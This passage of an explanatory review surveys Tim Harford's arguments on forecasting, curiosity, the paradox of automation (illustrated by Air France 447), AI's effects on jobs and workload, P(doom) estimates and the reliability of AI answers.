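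Experts' expectations may have done far more damage in March 2020. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that infections were doubling every five or six days, although British data pointed to every three or four. Over 12 days, infections grow fourfold if they double every six days and sixteenfold if they double every three. Harford suspects that the government's advisers trusted detailed models based on early Chinese data and found it hard to adjust when patchy British figures contradicted them. He presents this as a bet and says it is unclear exactly what went wrong.

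### Curiosity

Harford adds a golden rule to the ten, which is to be curious. He relies for evidence on Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, who published a study of science curiosity with four colleagues in 2017. They measured curiosity partly by showing people video clips, some about science, and recording how engaged they were. The samples had 2,500 and 3,000 people, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Curiosity About Science Helps to Offset Political Biases*.

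Kahan explains the main experiment in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*. Each person saw two headlines about climate science and picked the story that seemed more interesting. One headline supported the view that people are warming the planet, and the other cast doubt on it. The researchers varied which of the two was a surprise:

- Some people could choose between surprising evidence that Arctic ice was melting even faster than expected and "still more evidence" that warming had slowed.
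- The rest could choose between surprising evidence that ice was increasing in Antarctica and "still more evidence" linking warming to extreme weather.

People with little curiosity about science tended to pick the story that suited their politics, while more curious people tended to pick the surprising one, even when it went against their politics. Moderately curious people were 32 percentage points more likely than moderately incurious people to choose the story that challenged them, with a margin of error of 19 points either way.

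The team also found that partisans who knew more about science disagreed more about global warming and fracking, but that this pattern faded among the most curious. Other psychologists have found only weak evidence that better reasoning drives partisans apart, so there may be less of this effect for curiosity to reduce.

Harford told Numberphile that curiosity has "a proven effect" in neutralising political bias, at least to some extent. Kahan, more cautiously, writes that experiments never prove anything and that this one adds some weight to one side of the scale. The experiment recorded which story people wanted to read, and choosing an unwelcome story is only the first step towards changing your mind.

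Harford's favourite kind of mistake shows what he means by curiosity. More or Less once ran an item on mathematical errors in music, including a song in which Kate Bush sings a long string of the digits of pi and gets it wrong. Harford said her version must still appear somewhere in pi, because the digits go on for ever. A mathematician wrote in to say this doesn't follow. The number 0.101001000100001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, also goes on for ever without repeating, but it never contains a 2. Bush's digits would be certain to appear if pi were a normal number, in which every string of digits turns up as often as every other string of the same length. Almost all numbers are normal, but nobody had proved that pi is. Harford had never heard of any of this and was delighted to learn it, which was easier because nobody had a political stake in the answer.

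He has since adapted the method for readers aged 9 to 12 in *The Truth Detective*, which Ollie Mann illustrated. Five Books' *Books by Tim Harford* describes its cast of "truth detectives" and "truth villains", and its lessons on confirmation bias and the difference between correlation and causation. Harford keeps asking readers questions, which is a sensible way to encourage curiosity. However, Kahan's team measured curiosity that people already had, so their results don't show whether a book will make anyone more curious.

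## Forecasting, automation and AI

At Shell, Harford learned to prepare for the future without predicting it. The scenario planners asked specialists what might happen to, for example, Brazil over the next ten years or hydrogen-powered cars over the next fifty, and turned the answers into a story. Harford told Numberphile that in the perfect exercise, the story is "almost like sci-fi" and so coherent that listeners can see it happening. It might describe solar power overturning the oil industry. The storyteller then says this won't happen and tells a second story that contradicts the first.

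The first story makes a lot of complicated information memorable, and the second keeps people from treating the first as a forecast. An oil company that takes both seriously will hesitate to build a refinery that would be profitable in only one of them.

Shell's scenarios team owes its reputation to the oil shocks of the 1970s. In what Harford calls "the story that they tell", the team saw the shocks coming and saved Shell a lot of money. He doesn't vouch for the story or say how much money the team saved. The story is also harder to judge than a claim about a forecast, because a team that describes several futures has a good chance of including one that resembles what happens. Better evidence would be something Shell did before the shocks that other oil companies didn't.

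Harford's best argument for scenario planning is a case he retells in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) from Kees van der Heijden's book *Scenarios* (1996). Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. They hadn't thought seriously about whether customers would buy that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still have left the company with the wrong products. Harford says they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

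### Dentists, chimps and superforecasters

In 2013, when economists were still taking the blame for failing to predict the financial crisis, Harford told Mesure that they had walked into a trap by saying they could forecast, although "no serious economist thinks we can". Borrowing a comparison from the economist John Maynard Keynes, he said that nobody expects a dentist to predict how many teeth a patient will have at 80, only to give good advice and fix problems.

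But giving advice also involves forecasting. A dentist who recommends brushing expects it to prevent decay, and Harford, who was then recommending that governments promise a bit of inflation, must have expected the promise to do some good. The comparison with dentists is a better argument against forecasting the economy than against forecasting the effects of a particular policy.

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected checkable predictions about politics and economics from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. He published the results in 2005. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) says the specialists did barely better than chimps throwing darts.

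Tetlock later showed that some people do forecast measurably better than others, and in Superforecasting (2015) he and Dan Gardner described a select group of them. Harford accepts that their skill is real but is less sure how much it is worth. His figures come from ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. A forecaster who is always certain and right would score 100 on its index, and one who calls everything 50-50 would score 50. The last column below shows how far each group has got from 50 towards 100.

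| Forecaster | Score in October 2026 | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 38% |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 38% |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 26% |
| Large language models without special tuning | Over 61 | Over 22% |

Harford is not very impressed that ordinary language models forecast nearly as well as ordinary people, since both are closer to random guessing than to perfection. He finds the specialised systems far more impressive, but warns that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty but notes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, so a gap of 0.1 points can't show whether the superforecasters or the AI systems are better.

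Perfection is a harsh standard, though, because some political events may be nearly as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, on which nobody can score more than 50 on average. A superforecaster's 68.9 could be close to the best possible score on those questions.

Harford's other reservation is that people learn by working out a forecast, just as they do by drafting an essay, and they miss this if a machine does it for them, however accurate it is. He cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. These benefits are a good reason for a government or a company to keep making its own forecasts. They matter less for traffic and weather, where Harford agrees that people can simply act on the forecast.

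Harford prefers experiments to expert opinion where an experiment is possible. In *Experts know less than they like to think* (2026), he gives the example of dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. The Recovery trial found in the summer of 2020 that it greatly helped Covid-19 patients on ventilators. One doctor told Harford that this was common sense, but Martin Landray, one of the trial's leaders, remembered experts writing to say that the drug was so dangerous to these patients that testing it would be unethical.

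### Cheap inventions

Cuff's *What the Undercover Economist can reveal about the future of energy* reports a talk at a Shell summit in which Harford described two common mistakes about future technology. One is to concentrate on the most sophisticated invention and overlook the cheap ones. In the 1982 film *Blade Runner*, engineers can build an artificial woman so lifelike that even a specialist needs equipment to tell her from a human, but the hero rings her from a payphone in a bar. The film-makers had not imagined a phone small enough for a pocket. Harford's rule is "Cheap changes the world", and the same reasoning led him to choose paper over the printing press for his radio series.

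The other mistake is to imagine new machines in an unchanged society. In 1968 the BBC programme Tomorrow's World showed an office of the future where a middle-aged man in a three-piece suit sat at a Perspex desk, surrounded by young female secretaries. He had no computer, presumably because it would have looked too much like a typewriter, which a man of his rank would not have used.

Harford then predicted that Britain would rely heavily on solar power, other renewables and batteries, and that cheap sensors would help it cope when the sun went in. For example, a freezer would switch off for a few seconds, and a parked car would send electricity back to the house. The prediction applies his rule sensibly, but it wouldn't pass Tetlock's test because he set no deadline or measure of success. In Cuff's account, he also didn't follow it with a second story in which the sensors fail to catch on.

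### Flight 447 and the paradox of automation

Harford heard the story of Air France flight 447 on a podcast in 2015 and used it in *Messy* the following year, as the blogger Wink records in notes on the book. He told it at length in *Flying Too High*, a July 2024 episode of *Cautionary Tales*.

The plane, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. Its computer normally interprets the pilot's movements and blocks any that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings stop producing enough lift. Over the Atlantic, ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane lost its protection against stalling.

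The junior co-pilot, Pierre-Cédric Bonin, had almost no experience of flying the plane without this help. He needed only to keep it level for a couple of minutes while the sensors thawed, but he pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. An automated voice said "stall" more than 70 times in four minutes, but the crew apparently couldn't grasp that a stall was possible, because the computer prevented stalls in normal flight. By then the sensors were working again, and pointing the nose down early enough would have saved the plane, but the crew didn't do so in time and all 228 people on board died.

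Harford uses the crash of Air France flight 447 to explain the paradox of automation, drawing on the psychologist James Reason. The more reliable a machine is, the less practice its supervisors get at doing its job, and their skills decline. The captain of flight 447 had flown a plane manually for only four hours in the previous six months. Supervisors also need more skill than usual when they take over, because the machine fails only in unusual situations.

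*Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster* (Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik, 2017) also presents the crash as a case of a normally very safe system that quickly went out of control in an unusual situation. But Harford's account includes causes that had little to do with automation. The captain was short of sleep and went for a nap as the plane headed for thunderstorms. Later, nobody could tell whether "going down" was an order or a description. Harford also says that planes with these systems are much safer than older ones, so the paradox is a reason to give pilots more practice, not to remove the computers.

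In 2015 he took the story as a warning about self-driving cars. By 2024 he thought it applied to AI everywhere, and he had better evidence than a single crash. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, had paid professional recruiters to assess real CVs, randomly assigning them very good AI software, software they knew made mistakes, or no software. Recruiters with either kind of software chose more accurately than those with none, but those with the worse software did best because they stayed attentive. Those with the good software spent less time on each application and more or less left the decision to the computer.

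Harford also discusses a brainstorming experiment in which three researchers expected ChatGPT to multiply the number of ideas that teams produced. Instead, many teams stopped talking and stared at their screens, and their ideas were few and mediocre. Harford thinks they treated ChatGPT like a search engine, asking once and stopping at the first answer. He doesn't blame the software. A year later he described AI systems as "great brainstormers" and said he used them to prepare role-playing games.

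Both experiments show people paying less attention, which can happen on the first day. Harford also expects people to lose skills, which takes longer. In 2024 he said that this hadn't yet happened with modern AI, but that trouble was obviously coming.

### Jobs

In *Whose job is safe from AI?*, a July 2025 column, Harford argues that a job is a bundle of tasks. He opens with Martin Wolf, the FT's chief economics commentator, who had half convinced himself that gardener was the safest job in the world. The next morning, the FT published an article about robot weeders and laser scarecrows. Harford's view is that machines may take over some of a gardener's tasks, but will most likely change the job rather than eliminate it.

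Automation can make a job better or worse, depending on which tasks it takes over. The digital spreadsheet, which went on sale in 1979, took over the arithmetic that accounting clerks had done, and accountants took on more creative problems. The "Jennifer unit", a headset that tells warehouse workers which item to pick up next, removed the last of the thinking from a job that was already dull. Harford concludes that AI can make a boring job more boring and an interesting one more interesting.

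Harford's evidence comes from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), a paper by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who keep track of stock. Both jobs involved a lot of routine arithmetic, which computers took over. For inventory clerks, arithmetic had been the most skilled part of the work, so they became more like shelf-stackers and their wages fell. Accounting clerks were left with the tasks that needed judgment, and their wages rose. Harford therefore suggests that workers ask whether AI will do the most skilled part of their job or the chores they have never managed to get rid of.

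This question is useful for thinking about pay, but it only partly answers the question in Harford's title. Autor and Thompson expect wages and employment to move in opposite directions within each occupation. When a job comes to need less expertise, more people can do it, so pay falls and employers hire more. When it comes to need more expertise, pay rises but fewer people are employed. A worker in the second case could therefore lose the job even if they were right to expect it to become more interesting and better paid.

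In *What if AI just makes us work harder?* (March 2026), Harford discussed a University of California, Berkeley study of how technology workers used generative AI. The workers felt highly capable while using it, but busier and more stretched when they looked back. They took on tasks that had belonged to colleagues and filled their breaks with small pieces of work.

Harford uses economic theory to explain why people may not work less when a tool saves them time. A freelance programmer, paid by results, who can now do ten hours' work in two could earn the same as before and take the rest of the day off, which economists call the income effect. But each hour now earns five times as much, so she gives up more money by stopping early. This "substitution effect" encourages her to keep working, and economists can't tell from theory alone which effect will be stronger. She may also hurry because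 other programmers are getting the same tools and the price of code is about to collapse.

Harford's historical examples suggest a more lasting effect. PowerPoint led well-paid professionals to make their own slides, badly, and email filled evenings with messages of little value. The programmer's long hours should end when the price falls if she is like the alchemist, but not if AI is like email. Harford offers both explanations without choosing between them.

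Other reports from early users mostly agree with him. In *9th February 2026*, Willison (2026) quotes the same research and says that he gets a great deal done on two or three projects at once but feels mentally drained after an hour or two. In *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, Newport quotes a finding that the time AI users spent on focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9 per cent, but hardly changed for non-users. The comparison is suggestive, but people who took up AI may have been taking on different work anyway.

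Harford thinks better design could help. The economist Claudia Goldin has pointed out that pharmacists and vets can work limited hours for good pay because their jobs and computer systems let them hand over to an equally qualified colleague. AI agents could make such handovers easier, but he notes that people in the industry talk more about one brilliant person directing many agents.

### Catastrophic risk and regulation

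P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. Harford's column of 22 October 2026 starts from a tweet by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford agrees that nobody really knows. Tetlock's method is to define an event, set a deadline and wait to see whether the event happens, but if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be alive to score it.

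Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to overcome this problem. It asks AI forecasters about disasters of many sizes, from the loss of £1 billion or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe how often the smaller disasters happen, which may help them estimate the risk of larger ones if both have similar causes. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Hubinger is much more pessimistic, giving higher odds to a larger disaster over a shorter period.

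Harford asks what such estimates are for, without saying which is nearer the truth. He suggests that many predictions serve as small talk or attract attention, and accuses "AI merchants" of distracting people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. But a forecaster's motives don't show that the forecast is wrong, and Hinton was warning about the technology when he left Google. Even a rough number can affect a decision, because a government should spend far more to prevent a one-in-ten chance of extinction than a one-in-a-million chance. Harford's mainframe story shows that a number isn't enough to plan with, but it doesn't show that people should stop giving one.

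Harford takes the danger of AI seriously. He lists four subjects for serious conversation: how to regulate AI, the risk to jobs, the spread of misinformation, and how to stop AI from killing everyone. He doesn't say which regulations he would support.

### Reliability

In his column *AI Lessons from Uncle Screwtape* (5 November 2026), Harford corrects an account of C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave to an audience that year. Clark said that Lewis had written the book a century ago as letters from a junior demon to his boss, and that in one letter the demon welcomed the telephone as a way to keep people from God. Harford points out that the book came out in 1942, that the senior demon writes the letters, and that none of them mentions the telephone.

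Harford still finds it useful to compare AI with the telephone. In 1975 a fire at a New York telephone exchange cut off more than 100,000 lines for about three weeks. Two researchers surveyed several hundred of the people affected and found that two-thirds had felt isolated or uneasy, but a third had visited other people more often. The telephone had reduced both loneliness and meetings in person. Harford thinks AI has a similarly mixed effect on knowledge, because it can lead people to facts or give them a superficial answer that stops them from looking further.

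Clark made his mistakes himself, so they are not evidence about AI. Harford's evidence comes from his search for the source of another remark by Lewis, about keeping the radio on. Google's Gemini attributed it to The Screwtape Letters, but Lewis wrote it two decades after that book. Enthusiasts keep telling Harford that such inventions hardly ever happen now, and he replies that he still sees them. One wrong answer shows that the problem persists but not how common it is, and on More or Less Harford would want to know how many answers had been checked.

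A lower error rate wouldn't remove Harford's worry, because the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study paid less attention when their software was better. He ends with a letter of his own, in which Screwtape advises his nephew to let the human distrust AI in theory, as long as the human thinks himself too important to check any particular fact.
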